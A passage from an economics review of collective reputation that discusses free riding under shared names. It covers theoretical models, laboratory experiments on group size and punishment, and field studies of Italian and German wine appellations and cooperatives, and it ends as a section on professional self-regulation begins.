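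A named driver does have a reason to think further ahead. The earlier good review will soon drop out of view, and today's ride will then matter more. The named driver gets all of this later benefit, whereas anonymous drivers share it. Neeman and colleagues therefore find that a shared name gives stronger incentives when firms are sufficiently impatient, although it sometimes does so for very patient firms too. They expect shared names to work best in trades that need specialist knowledge most firms already have, such as expensive watches. Where most firms lack the knowledge, individual names give stronger incentives.

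Sharing a name can strengthen incentives because buyers are unsure which member deserves the credit for a success, though the same uncertainty makes free riding possible. The uncertainty helps only when a firm's own reputation would otherwise reach a level where another success no longer mattered. The main model also has just two firms, so each firm's effect on the shared reputation is diluted about as little as it can be in a group.

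Fleckinger and colleagues also assume that a good reputation can reduce effort, but they let producers differ in the cost of making a good product. Experts identify a good product with probability e, and it then sells for 1. Every other product sells for μ, the probability that an unidentified product is good. Experts never expose a bad product. A producer whose cost is θ will make a good product if

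θ ≤ e(1 − μ)

When the group's reputation, μ, is high, expert recognition adds little to the price, so producers have little incentive to seek it. Producers with high costs choose to free ride, which lowers the group's reputation and gives the others more reason to seek recognition.

In a numerical example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and experts identify two out of every three good products. If buyers know each producer's cost and judge each one individually, a producer with a cost of 0.2 makes a good product with probability 0.875, and one with a cost of 0.6 with probability 0.25. If they all share a name, every producer with a cost below 0.5 makes a good product and no others do. Average quality rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Total surplus, the value of the products minus the cost of making them, rises from 0.333 to 0.375, partly because the producers with the lowest costs now make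 all the good products.

The model has infinitely many producers, so none of them can affect the group's reputation. They make an effort only because experts sometimes identify an individual producer's good work, so the result is not evidence that a shared reputation disciplines a large group. The result also depends on the assumption that outsiders learn only good news. In Tirole's model, outsiders learn about bad conduct instead, and general distrust makes good conduct less worthwhile.

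The efficient producers in Fleckinger and colleagues' model would rather leave the group. In the example, a producer with a cost of 0.2 earns 0.70 alone and 0.55 under the shared name, while one with a cost of 0.6 earns 0.10 alone and 0.25 under the shared name. If producers are free to leave, those with the lowest costs leave first and the group breaks up, even though its members earn more in total by staying together.

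Payments within the group can prevent this. Each producer could pay a fee of 1 to join and receive a bonus of 1/e, or 1.5 in the example, whenever experts identify their product as good. The fees exactly cover the bonuses, and every producer then finds it worthwhile to make a good product. Producers who cannot afford the fee could instead sell through a common retailer that pays 1.5 for each product identified as good and nothing for the rest. Both schemes allow cheating, because producers could falsely claim that experts had recognised their work, and the retailer could deny that they had.

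## Laboratory experiments on group reputation and group size

In a laboratory, experimenters can control exactly what buyers learn about sellers and observe how the sellers behave. Huck and Lünser (2007), in *Group Reputations*, did this with 144 students at University College London. Each group had four buyers and four sellers, who kept their roles for 30 rounds. In every round, a computer randomly paired each buyer with a seller. The buyer decided whether to buy, and the seller decided whether to supply high or low quality. The instructions called the players A and B and never mentioned buying or selling, so professional pride can hardly have influenced them.

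| Outcome of a pairing | Buyer earns | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase | 20p | 15p |
| Purchase, high quality | 30p | 25p |
| Purchase, low quality | 5p | 50p |

Supplying high quality costs the seller 25p. A seller who always does so earns 10p more by making a sale than by not making one, so supplying high quality once must lead to two and a half further sales for the seller to recover the 25p. When four sellers share a reputation, the extra sales are spread across all of them, so the group needs ten further sales for that seller to recover the 25p. Everyone also knew when the game would end. If all players cared only about money and expected the same of each other, sellers would supply low quality in the last round, so nobody would buy then, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

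### Shared records and individual records

Huck and Lünser compared three kinds of information, with six groups for each. Some groups had a shared record of how many of the four pairings in each past round had ended in no purchase, high quality or low quality. In other groups, sellers had labels, and buyers could see how each seller had treated them but not how that seller had treated other buyers. In the remaining groups, sellers had no labels and buyers knew only the results of their own dealings.

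| What buyers knew | Pairings with a purchase | High quality when buyers bought | Pairings with a high-quality sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's record | 38% | 41% | 18% |
| Own dealings, sellers labelled | 31% | 59% | 19% |
| Own dealings, sellers unlabelled | 21% | 19% | 5% |

The shared record more than tripled the rate of high-quality trade compared with no record, a statistically significant difference. It did about as well as individual records on this measure, but the comparison may hide a disadvantage of sharing a reputation, because buyers with the shared record saw four results per round while buyers with labelled sellers saw only their own. Huck and Lünser cite an earlier experiment by Bohnet and colleagues in which everyone saw the detailed history of every pairing, and trade was even more successful. Quality was also lower under the shared record than under individual ones,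 as dilution would predict, but the evidence for this difference is weak because there were so few groups.

Sellers could see the shared record too, so they could tell how many others were supplying low quality and respond to it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from sellers watching each other.

Buyers fared poorly under the shared record, although Huck and Lünser are optimistic about these results. Given the payoffs, buying is better than not buying only if the chance of high quality is above 60 per cent. Sellers supplied high quality between 46 and 52 per cent of the time in five of the six groups with a shared record, and 9 per cent of the time in the sixth, so buyers in all six groups would on average have earned more by never buying. Buyers with labelled sellers roughly broke even. The shared reputation kept trade going, but sellers received most of the gain.

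In the sixth group, a good reputation never formed. Nobody bought in the first two rounds, and the two buyers who bought in the third both received low quality. One seller supplied high quality in the fourth round, but demand stayed close to zero from then on. Once buyers have left, a seller has little to gain from supplying high quality and few chances to demonstrate it. Tirole's model has a similar trap, but there it lasts because outsiders cannot tell newcomers from members who cheated in the past. In this group the same four sellers stayed throughout, and two low-quality sales were apparently enough to keep buyers away.

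Huck and Lünser conclude that a group reputation needs an initial "leap of faith" by buyers. With the failed group excluded, buyers bought in 44 per cent of pairings under the shared record and 31 per cent under individual records. The gap was widest in the first half of the experiment. This fits their explanation, though excluding a group because it failed makes the comparison less reliable.

The published version of the study, *Group reputations* (Huck and Lünser, 2010), also included larger groups. Huck and Lünser report that trust broke down in these, and they limit their optimism to small groups. The abstract gives neither the size of the larger groups nor their rates of trade, so it supports the claim that trust is weaker in larger groups but not any particular size limit. Dilution predicts this result, but larger groups differ in other ways too. With four sellers, a buyer has a one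 in four chance of meeting the same seller again in the next round, and this chance falls as sellers are added. Each seller also has to rely on more people whose intentions are unknown.

### Changing the number without changing the payoff

Economists and psychologists often study the effects of group size with a public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among the players. The game creates the same temptation to free ride as a shared reputation does, but it has no outside buyers who form expectations about the group, so it cannot show how a reputation grows or collapses.

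In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) had 820 people in the United States play this game once, online, in groups of 4, 20 or 40. Each player had 20 tokens. In one set of groups, each token given was worth 1.6 tokens to the whole group whatever its size, so the giver's own return shrank as the group grew. In another set, the giver's own return stayed at 0.4, so each token given was worth far more in total to a large group than to a small one.

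| Group size | Giver's return per token | Whole group's return per token | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 16 | 13.2 |

When the giver's return shrank, groups of 20 contributed significantly less than groups of four. Players in groups of 20 also expected less from the others and had less faith that the group could succeed. When the giver's return stayed the same, group size made no significant difference. So far, these results support the dilution argument.

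The groups of 40 fit this pattern less well. Players in them got the smallest return from giving, but their average contribution was not significantly different from that of groups of four or 20. Wu and colleagues suspect that selfish players may have been more likely to abandon the study if they were in a group of 40, but they have no data on those who left. The incentives hardly differ between the two larger sizes. A player who gives a token loses 0.60 of it on balance in a group of four, 0.92 in a group of 20 and 0.96 in a group of 40, so most of the effect of dilution should appear by a group size of 20.

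These choices involved very little money. Each token gave a player a 0.05 per cent chance of winning two dollars, so all 20 tokens were worth two cents. People who give up two cents for strangers may still refuse to give up a fifth of their income for their region's reputation. A group of 40 is also much smaller than the 16,000 growers of Champagne.

Players in groups of every size gave more than half their tokens, although each token they gave cost them money. Concern for the group's reputation may increase such generosity when outsiders are watching. Engelmann and colleagues (2018) found that children shared more when their group's total donations were public than when donations were private, even though nobody could see individual donations. The sellers in Huck and Lünser's experiment may have had a similar motive.

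### Uncertainty about what the others will do

Larger groups can also find it harder to cooperate even when individual incentives are not diluted. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) isolated this effect by keeping the main payoffs the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the basic version of their game, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6. When some but not all of the others cooperated, a player's earnings depended on the proportion who did.

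Players could change their choice at any moment. The game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average, so no known last round could undermine cooperation. Everyone could see how many players were cooperating, but in groups of more than two they could not see which ones.

Because the payoffs are the same, cooperation is no harder to sustain in a group of nine than in a pair if everyone expects it. But players do not know what to expect, and this strategic uncertainty grows with the number of players. Suppose each player either cooperates until somebody defects or defects from the start. A single defector then ends cooperation for everyone. If each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating at the start, a player in a pair can be 90 per cent confident that cooperation will last. A player in a group of nine needs all eight others to cooperate, which has a chance of 0.9^8,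 or 43 per cent.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann calculate how confident a player must be in each of the others before it pays to start by cooperating. For the basic payoffs, the minimum probability is

p = [(1 − δ)/δ]^(1/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of players and δ is the chance that the game continues for another tenth of a second, about 0.9983. The required confidence is 0.2 per cent in a pair, 12 per cent in a group of four and 45 per cent in a group of nine. People take longer than a tenth of a second to react to a defection, so the true figures are probably higher, but they would rise with N in the same way.

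Average cooperation fell with each increase in group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Between the first seven and last seven of the 21 games in a session, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three. Groups of four or more did not improve, and they usually lost nearly all their cooperation within the first minute of a game. The evidence comes from only three sessions with about 70 students, but the decline with group size is large and steady.

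In three further sessions, players could choose any level of cooperation from none to full. Cooperation was much lower than when they had only two choices, even though the wider range might have let them build trust gradually. The finding is relevant to producers, who can usually lower quality a little at a time.

Strategic uncertainty would make no difference in the 100/N calculation, because a grower there gains the same amount from good conduct whatever the others do. It matters when one member's good conduct is worthwhile only if others behave well too, as with trigger strategies or buyers who abandon a name after a few failures. In such cases, raising the reward for quality may help less than giving members a reason to trust each other. Because of strategic uncertainty, researchers who find worse conduct in larger groups in the field also cannot attribute all of the difference to dilution.

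### Punishment by the group itself

If a shared reputation gives members too little incentive, the group can add its own incentives. Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, tested whether this works when outsiders cannot identify individuals. Players in their trust game changed partners at random and knew only which group a partner belonged to. The experiment separately varied whether players shared information about the past transactions of a group's members and whether a group could punish its own members, which gave four combinations.

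When information was shared, a group's good conduct led to larger gains from trade later on and bad conduct led to smaller ones, as in Huck and Lünser's failed group. The possibility of punishment had a more dependable effect, since the threat alone discouraged bad behaviour. This supports the idea that discipline within a group can replace the incentive that dilution removes. However, Kimbrough and Rubin did not vary group size, so their comparison does not show whether the threat would work as well in a larger group.

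A second experiment by Wu and colleagues had 1,132 participants, again in groups of 4, 20 and 40, who each chose whether to give all 20 of their tokens or none. Roughly a third chose anonymously. Others knew that group members would learn of their choice and could then pay one token to take three from them. The rest knew that group members would learn of their choice and then pick partners for another task. This last condition gave each player an individual reputation, so it tests traceability rather than collective reputation.

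Both arrangements increased giving. The threat of punishment multiplied the odds of giving (the number who gave divided by the number who did not) by 1.7, and individual reputation multiplied them by 2.3. Wu and colleagues conclude that both work regardless of group size, because they found no significant interaction with size. This is less certain for punishment, which multiplied the odds by about 2.8 in groups of four, but by only 1.5 in groups of 20 and 1.3 in groups of 40. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect declines as groups grow. Group size made no clear difference among the anonymous players in this experiment, which weakens the evidence from the first.

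In both studies the experimenters provided the means of punishment. Real groups usually have to agree on it first, and Olson expected that to be harder for large groups. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) tested this with 308 students in fixed groups of 4, 8 or 12. In each of 20 rounds, players could volunteer for an agreement that would force its members to contribute their full 10 points to a public good. Earlier work by Kosfeld and colleagues had shown that such an agreement is equivalent to one that enforces contributions through sanctions. The agreement took effect only if all the volunteers then voted for it. Players who had not volunteered could still contribute nothing.

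The experimenters multiplied contributions by 2.4 and divided them equally among the group, and each member of an agreement paid 1 point towards its cost. In a group of four, everyone earns 23 if all four join and 10 if nobody contributes. If three join, they earn 17 each while the outsider earns 28. Each of the three earns 7 points more than without the agreement, but some people would rather give up those points than let the outsider profit from their efforts.

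| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agreement took effect | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Average contribution under an agreement | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Groups with at least one persistent objector | 42% | 77% | 90% |

Once an agreement took effect, it worked about as well in groups of 12 as in groups of four, but larger groups had more trouble reaching one. About one player in five always voted against agreements that left a few people out, and this proportion did not change significantly with group size. Because the vote had to be unanimous, a single objector could block an agreement, and larger groups were more likely to include an objector. The objectors nearly always accepted an agreement that covered everybody, but all the players volunteered in only 2 per cent of cases in groups of 12, compared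 with 37 per cent in groups of four. People who had stayed out were also less likely to change their minds after a failed vote if they were in a larger group.

Free riding reappears when a group tries to create the rules that would prevent it. The experiment held the profitability of agreements constant for any given share of members, so smaller gains from agreeing cannot explain the decline. The decline does depend heavily on the requirement that volunteers agree unanimously. A trade association does not face the same veto if it votes by majority or can ask a legislature to bind everyone, as the Washington apple growers did. Detemple and Kosfeld cite field research by Agrawal and Goyal in which communities of 60 to 80 households were the most successful at organising collective action. Those communities were at least five times the size of the laboratory groups that almost always failed,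 so they presumably could make and enforce rules in ways the students could not.

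## Field studies of wine appellations and wine cooperatives

Wine producers share names in groups far larger than any laboratory can assemble, and critics have rated their wines for decades. An appellation is a protected regional name, such as Barolo, that many producers may use. Each producer makes and sells its own wine, normally with both its own name and the region's on the label. A wine cooperative is a winery owned by growers, which pools their grapes and sells the wine under its own label. Buyers can therefore trace a bottle of Barolo to its producer, but not a cooperative's wine to a grower. The cooperative can trace grapes to the grower who delivered them, at least until it mixes them.

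### Size and reputation among Italian appellations

Castriota and Delmastro (2015), in *The Economics of Collective Reputation*, studied what determines the reputation of Italian appellations. They compared appellations in 2008 and followed them from 1978 to 2008. Reputation did not simply rise or fall with group size. They concluded that free entry may not be the best policy because of free riding. Their working paper, *Inside the black box of collective reputation* (Castriota and Delmastro, 2011), mentions no earlier empirical test of what determines a group's reputation.

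A student's class-blog summary of the article, also called *The Economics of Collective Reputation* (2016), gives more detail. The measure of reputation was the one-to-four-star rating that the wine writer Hugh Johnson gives each appellation in his guide. The 2008 comparison kept the 723 of 1,424 Italian wines that had an international standing. Reputation rose with size up to a peak, after which free riding became a problem.

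This is the pattern that Fishman and colleagues predict for producers who decide separately. Neither the article's abstract nor the student's summary gives a figure for the peak, so the finding supports the idea of a limit but does not show where it is. The abstract's reference to free entry suggests that "size" means the number of producers. If the study measured vineyard area or output instead, the result would be weaker evidence of dilution.

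Reputation may rise with size partly because a good name attracts producers, so successful appellations grow. Castriota and Delmastro tried to limit this problem by using each appellation's size in 2006 to explain its reputation in 2008. But they also found that reputation depends heavily on the past, and that an appellation with a history of bad conduct is more likely to get stuck with a bad name. If reputations last for decades, an appellation's size in 2006 already reflects much of the reputation it had in 2008. The effect of reputation on size cannot explain why the largest appellations did worse, though. It makes large appellations look better than they otherwise would, so it may even hide some of the damage from free riding.

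Differences in land could explain the decline. When a famous region expands, the new vineyards may have poorer soil or a less suitable climate, because growers planted the best sites first. Average quality then falls even if everyone takes as much care as before. Following the same appellations for 30 years helps separate the effect of land from the effect of care, since soil hardly changes, but not if the boundaries moved during that time. A better test would be to check whether wine from the original vineyards got worse after the newcomers arrived.

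Johnson's stars measure collective reputation reasonably well but are a less reliable guide to how producers behave, because names can influence critics' opinions. Frick, Kaimann and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Variations in the Returns to Credible Signals of Product Quality*, cite a study of Alsace wines by Negro and colleagues. Tasters in that study scored biodynamic wines (from growers who follow lunar and cosmic rhythms, among other practices) higher than conventional ones when they could see the producer's name, but gave the two similar scores in blind tastings. If critics favor famous regions in the same way, they could keep giving an appellation four stars for years after its producers became careless.

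### Minimum standards in practice

Castriota and Delmastro also found that minimum quality standards and effective enforcement were among the main influences on an appellation's reputation. The standards typically cover yields, grape varieties, growing practices, alcohol content and ageing. Limits on yields matter because a vine with fewer grapes usually produces better ones.

DOCG ("controlled and guaranteed denomination of origin") is Italy's highest wine classification. According to the student's summary, DOCG appellations had significantly better reputations only when the analysis left out the quality standards. This suggests that the better reputation of DOCG wines comes from the standards rather than the official label.

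It is harder to show that strict rules cause a good reputation, because producers with a valuable name have more to lose from a poor bottle and so have more reason to adopt strict rules. If large groups find it harder to agree on rules, as they did in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, size may damage a reputation partly through lax rules. An analysis that compares large and small appellations with equally strict rules would miss that part of the damage.

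Appellations have better means of making rules than the students in that experiment. Zago (2014), in *Collective Reputation in Agricultural Markets*, explains that the law usually lets the group decide who may join, how members must produce, how to check them and whom to expel. Members decide democratically, so one objector cannot block a rule. But they often disagree, because an opportunity that benefits some producers may seem to others to threaten the appellation's name.

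### What a famous name adds to the price

Members of a group have a reason to protect a shared name only if it is worth something to them. In *Identifying the collective reputation premium*, Castriota, Frumento and Suppressa (2024) tried to measure that value by comparing similar wines from either side of an appellation's border. They used 698 wines from one part of Piedmont, all made entirely from Nebbiolo grapes. Producers throughout the area may call such a wine Langhe, and those in certain places may use a more specific name, such as Barolo. The borders mostly follow municipal boundaries, so vineyards just inside and just outside should have similar soil and weather.

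Barolo cost about three times as much as Langhe on average. Much of that gap reflected differences in the wines and wineries. Barolo still cost about 57 per cent more than Langhe wines of the same rating and age from wineries of similar size and reputation. The result was almost the same when Castriota and colleagues looked only at wines from within 10 kilometres of the Barolo area. In the corresponding estimates for the other names, Barbaresco cost about 46 per cent more than Langhe, Nebbiolo d'Alba cost about the same, and Roero cost about 22 per cent less.

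The 57 per cent figure is approximate. A producer inside the Barolo area may sell a Nebbiolo wine under either name and will presumably save the best wine for the more expensive one. If the ratings capture only part of this difference in quality, the estimate is too high. If the name Barolo led tasters to give higher ratings, the ratings already include some of its reputation and the estimate is too low.

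These results show how much producers could lose, but not whether that makes them behave well. Barolo's producers share a name worth protecting, whereas a Roero producer who sells poor wine gives up no premium by harming the name. Barolo also supplied 440 of the wines in the comparison and Roero only 33, but Barolo's higher price would itself attract more producers, so the difference does not show that a larger group builds a better reputation.

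Prices also seem to respond slowly to changes in quality. Zago cites a study of Bordeaux by Landon and Smith, who found that reputation affected price about twenty times as much as the current wine's quality did. A producer who becomes careless can therefore expect to charge nearly the old price for a while, as in Winfree and McCluskey's model.

### Producers with names of their own

Wine labels usually show more than the regional name. In work on Californian wine that Zago also describes, Costanigro and colleagues found that the regional name mattered most for inexpensive wines, while the names of individual producers and wines mattered more for expensive ones. Buyers have more reason to find out who made a wine when the bottle is expensive. Dilution should therefore be a greater problem for cheap wine than for expensive wine from the same region.

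Frick and colleagues' study of Germany supports the view that a producer's own name matters even in a region with a good reputation. They used 51,069 entries from the Gault Millau wine guide for 2010 to 2017, covering 1,396 wineries, and sorted the main regions into three groups:

| Standing of the region | Regions |
|---|---|
| High | Mosel, Nahe, Rheingau |
| Medium | Baden, Franken, Württemberg |
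| Low | Pfalz, Rheinhessen |

Wineries with a good reputation of their own charged significantly more, by a similar premium, in all three groups of regions. Organic and biodynamic production brought a meaningful premium only in the regions with low standing. Frick and colleagues suggest that a winery there has more need to stand out. A German winery therefore gains from good conduct even if it makes no visible difference to the region's reputation. Frick and colleagues sorted the regions by yield per hectare and by how many of their wineries belonged to the VDP, an association of elite producers. They did not relate conduct to the number of wineries in a region.

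The VDP is itself a shared reputation, but its members screen applicants and keep monitoring each other after admission. Frick and colleagues describe a region's name as common property from which careless producers gain more than careful ones. This gives the best producers a reason to create a second name that careless producers cannot use. Fleckinger and colleagues' model similarly predicts that the producers who can make good wine most cheaply will be the first to leave a shared name. The German producers did not have to leave, because they could put both names on the bottle.

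Belonging to the VDP brings higher prices, but this does not show that membership makes anyone work harder. Castriota and colleagues point out that a winery can join only if an existing member invites it and the others approve. The members were presumably good producers before they joined.

### Bottles and members

The comparison that comes closest to separating the effects of output and membership concerns wineries, though later authors have described it more broadly. Fishman and colleagues cite it as evidence that a brand's reputation rises with the number of bottles and falls with the number of producers who share the brand. The two findings together fit their theory better than either would alone. More bottles from the same producers give buyers more to judge by without making free riding more tempting, while adding producers without adding bottles only makes free riding more tempting.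 On its own, a rise in reputation with output could be due to larger advertising budgets. A fall with membership might occur because large groups tend to make cheap wine in bulk, if nobody had accounted for output.

*Individual and Collective Reputation* (Castriota and Delmastro, 2008) studies 581 wineries in north-west Italy. In the study, the bottles are those of an individual winery, and the members are the growers in a cooperative. Zago also describes the result as one about cooperatives. The study therefore does not show that an appellation's reputation falls as more producers use it. It is still relevant to dilution, because the members of a cooperative share a label and each decides how to grow grapes.

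Castriota and Delmastro used two ratings of each winery, one from Johnson's international guide and one from the Italian guide *L'Espresso*, both on a scale from zero to three. The figures below are calculated from their estimates, which hold other features of the winery constant, such as its age. The ranges cover four versions of the analysis.

| Change | Effect on international rating | Effect on national rating |
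|---|---|---|
| Twice as many bottles | 55 to 66% higher | 51 to 68% higher |
| Twice as many cooperative members | 14 to 16% lower | 23 to 26% lower |
| Twice as many of both | 32 to 40% higher | 14 to 25% higher |

The last row matters because new members normally bring grapes with them. If the estimates are right, a cooperative that doubles in size by admitting growers like its existing ones would have a better reputation, because the effect of the extra output outweighs that of the extra members. Winfree and McCluskey's model gives the opposite result because groups in that model gain nothing from selling more.

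However, the estimated benefit of output comes mostly from private wineries, which made up 95 per cent of the sample. It may also have little to do with what buyers learn from extra bottles, because a large winery can spend more on equipment and advertising, and critics are more likely to notice it. Reputation may also affect output, since a winery with a good reputation can sell more wine. Castriota and Delmastro compared 2006 ratings with 2005 output, but a one-year gap is too short to rule this out.

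The evidence on membership is even weaker. Only about 29 of the wineries were cooperatives, the largest of which had about 2,500 members. Johnson's guide included 67 of the 581 wineries, so if cooperatives were as likely as the others to appear, only three or four of them did. The analysis also treated a private winery as a cooperative with one member. Part of the estimated effect may therefore come from differences between cooperatives and private wineries rather than between large and small cooperatives. Cooperatives as a class did not have significantly worse ratings, which is some evidence against this. But no version of the analysis included both membership and cooperative status to separate the two possibilities.

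Castriota and Delmastro's later article, *Seller Reputation* (2012), reports that ownership status plays no role in a winery's reputation, which agrees with the finding for cooperatives as a class. The article's abstract does not mention the number of members, so the earlier result about membership rests mainly on the 2008 study.

In the 2008 study, a winery's rating was roughly 15 to 20 per cent lower for every additional tenth of its grapes that it bought from other growers. A grower who sells to someone else's winery is in much the same position as a member of a cooperative, because people who buy the wine will not connect it with the grower. But a winery might also buy grapes because it has chosen to make cheaper wine.

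High yields went with worse ratings in the Italian guide but had no clear effect in the international one. Producing a DOCG wine improved a winery's international rating but had no clear effect on its Italian rating after controlling for the appellation's reputation. Castriota and Delmastro attribute these differences to critics near the vineyards knowing what happens there, while those further away rely on official labels. Some buyers may therefore be able to judge a grower individually when others cannot.

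### How payment by weight rewards poor grapes

A cooperative can weaken incentives more than an appellation does, depending on how it pays its members. Castriota and Delmastro describe the simplest arrangement, in which the cooperative pays every member the same price per kilogram of grapes, so a member who delivers more grapes gets a larger share of the revenue regardless of their quality.

Suppose a grower can harvest 8 tonnes of good grapes, worth €2.00 a kilogram, or let the vines carry more fruit and harvest 12 tonnes of poor grapes, worth €1.20. The good harvest is worth €16,000 and the poor one €14,400, so a grower selling alone would choose the good one. Now suppose several such growers form a cooperative, which sells the pooled harvest for exactly what it is worth and pays everyone the same price per kilogram. The table shows what one grower earns by choosing the poor harvest while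 all the others choose the good one.

| Members | Income from good grapes | Income from poor grapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €16,000 | €14,400 |
| 2 | €16,000 | €18,240 |
| 10 | €16,000 | €22,629 |
| 100 | €16,000 | €23,857 |
| 1,000 | €16,000 | €23,986 |

In a cooperative of 100, a grower who switches to poor grapes earns an extra €7,857, while the value of the total harvest falls by €1,600. The other 99 members cover both amounts, losing about €96 each. If everyone switches, each member earns €14,400, which is less than if all had chosen quality.

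Unlike free riding on an appellation's name, this does not depend on buyers being slow to notice. The grower gains even if buyers judge the pooled wine perfectly, though any delay in their judgment adds to the temptation. The number of members also matters less than in an appellation. With these figures, poor grapes are the better choice for a grower in a cooperative of only two members, and most of the temptation is there with ten. A comparison of cooperatives with 100 and 1,000 members might therefore find little difference in quality, even if payment by weight had ruined the wine of both.

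Payment by quality removes the problem. If the cooperative pays €2.00 for good grapes and €1.20 for poor ones, the large harvest again brings in €14,400. The payments do not have to match the true values. Growers will choose quality as long as the price for poor grapes is below €1.33, since 12 tonnes at that price would bring in €16,000. Grading can also be imperfect. If good grapes always pass, the large harvest still does not pay provided the winery mistakes fewer than about one poor load in six for a good one. These limits are almost the same for ten members as for a thousand.

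Admission rules can make the incentive problem worse. Castriota and Delmastro note that some cooperatives cannot reject applicants. Such a cooperative must either inspect more growers as it expands or accept lower quality. They add that three of the five largest wineries in Italy are cooperatives specialising in low-quality wine. Those wineries may have become large because cheap wine sells in large quantities, so their size may not be the cause of their low quality.

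Members who cannot sell their stake when they leave may also be unwilling to pay for new equipment, which would reduce quality even without free riding. But Castriota and Delmastro cite Maietta and Sena's study of 979 Italian wine firms, which found no difference in investment between cooperatives and conventional firms.

### Comparisons with private wineries

*Structure, organization and a vision* (Schamel, 2019) summarises research on how cooperatives perform, including work by Pennerstorfer and Weiss that combines a theoretical model with evidence from Austria. In their model, a cooperative cannot control how much its members deliver, so each delivers too much, which lowers quality. As the model predicts, Austrian cooperatives made lower-quality wine than other kinds of firm.

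Frick reached a similar result for Germany in 2004. Private wineries, particularly those managed by their owners, made much better wine than cooperatives. But publicly held wineries also did worse than private ones. Growers do not normally share revenue in a publicly held winery, so diluted incentives among growers are unlikely to explain its poor results. Perhaps an owner who runs the winery takes more care than anyone else, which may also explain some of the gap between private wineries and cooperatives.

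Schamel found that German wine cooperatives gained less than they could have from recognised signs of quality. He attributes this partly to how they govern themselves and partly to the difficulty of monitoring individual growers.

All three studies compare cooperatives with other firms, and as Schamel describes them, none tests whether quality falls as a cooperative gains members. They support the claim that pooling grapes can harm quality, but a cooperative differs from a private winery in many ways besides the number of people who make decisions. It may have inherited worse vineyards, or its members may want a reliable outlet for their grapes more than they want high ratings. Valette and colleagues found that French wine cooperatives survived longer than incorporated wineries and attributed this to spreading losses across the members, a benefit that a comparison of quality alone does not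 measure.

### Why cooperatives succeed in South Tyrol

The cooperatives of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, are an exception. Schamel (2014), in *Wine quality, reputation, denominations*, compared cooperatives with private wineries in South Tyrol and the neighbouring province of Trentino. The 2019 article reports that South Tyrol's cooperatives did well against their local competitors, earning one premium for wine quality and another for collective reputation. Trentino's cooperatives did less well. Schamel attributes the difference to how the cooperatives operate, particularly their use of prices that depend on grape quality. Since both provinces have cooperatives, pooling grapes under one label cannot be enough to cause poor quality.

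Schamel surveyed 236 growers from all 13 cooperatives in South Tyrol. Most were small growers, and the average holding was 1.8 hectares of vines. About 84 per cent reported that their cooperative graded grapes by eye, usually when the winemaker received them, and 35 per cent reported that it assessed acidity. About 65 per cent reported requirements or activities in the vineyard, such as thinning the bunches before harvest. Thinning limits how much a grower can produce, and grading identifies poor grapes before they go into the pool.

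Schamel first examined what made members feel they shared a common vision with the rest of the cooperative, which they rated from one to five. Other things being equal, the rating was 0.40 points higher with visual grading, 0.34 with vineyard management and 0.43 with regular training. Trust, commitment and a close relationship with the winemaker were also associated with a stronger common vision. These results are somewhat reassuring, because inspection might have made members feel that the cooperative did not trust them. However, all the answers came from the same questionnaire, and a contented member may give favourable answers to every question.

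Schamel then compared what growers earned per kilogram with the regional average, which was €2.23 in 2015. Growers were more likely to be in a higher pay group if they had a stronger common vision, took part in the cooperative's affairs or received advice on their vineyards. Each extra hectare a grower had also multiplied the odds of being in a higher group by about 1.4. He suggests that larger growers have more income at stake. This fits the argument about market share, since a member who supplies more of the grapes also receives more of the benefit from improving them.

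These factors explain only part of the variation in pay. The model put 48 per cent of growers in the correct one of three pay groups, compared with 39 per cent for always guessing the most common group. It left out grape variety and vineyard location, both of which could affect the price. Because it compared only growers from successful cooperatives in one province, it cannot show which practices made those cooperatives successful.

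Other cooperatives pay for quality in different ways. Fares and Orozco describe French cooperatives that run tournaments, in which a grower's pay depends on how the grapes compare with those of other members. A tournament gives each grower a reason to improve even if the cooperative's reputation barely changes. The winery only has to rank the grapes, not estimate how much each load will add to the price of the wine.

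The South Tyrol survey does not relate quality or pay to the number of members in each cooperative, so it does not directly test the effect of size. It does suggest that when a cooperative pays by quality, the limit on size might come from personal relationships rather than grading. A winemaker can grade grapes without knowing the grower, and grading twice as many deliveries takes about twice as long. But one winemaker can know only so many growers well, and in Schamel's survey a close relationship with the winemaker had the clearest statistical link to a common vision. Castriota and Delmastro also cite work by Kandori on why informal sanctions weaken in larger communities, where information about individual conduct spreads less easily.

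## Professional bodies and audit firms of different sizes

Doctors, lawyers and accountants share a reputation with far more people than the members of a wine cooperative do, so each one's incentive to protect it should be severely diluted. Professions usually respond by giving a body the power to set standards and discipline members. Evans and Guinnane (2007), in *Collective Reputation, Professional Regulation and Franchising*, note that people have used this free-rider problem to justify state licensing. They ask when groups with different costs can create a common reputation that benefits them all.

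### When two professions can share a standard

Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, model two professions that offer a similar service. Clients can tell which profession a practitioner belongs to, but they never meet the same practitioner twice. Practitioners therefore gain nothing individually from doing good work, and none of them do it unless a regulator insists. The regulator decides for all the members and can enforce any standard it chooses. Whatever it promises, clients expect a high standard only if enforcing one would raise the profession's profits.

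Suppose good work is worth 10 to a client and poor work is worth nothing. Each practitioner has up to four clients per period. The first three cost 4 each to serve, and the fourth costs nothing extra. Good work also requires a fixed outlay each period. This outlay could be anything from 0 to 18, and its size in one profession is unrelated to its size in the other. Income next period counts for nine tenths as much as income now.

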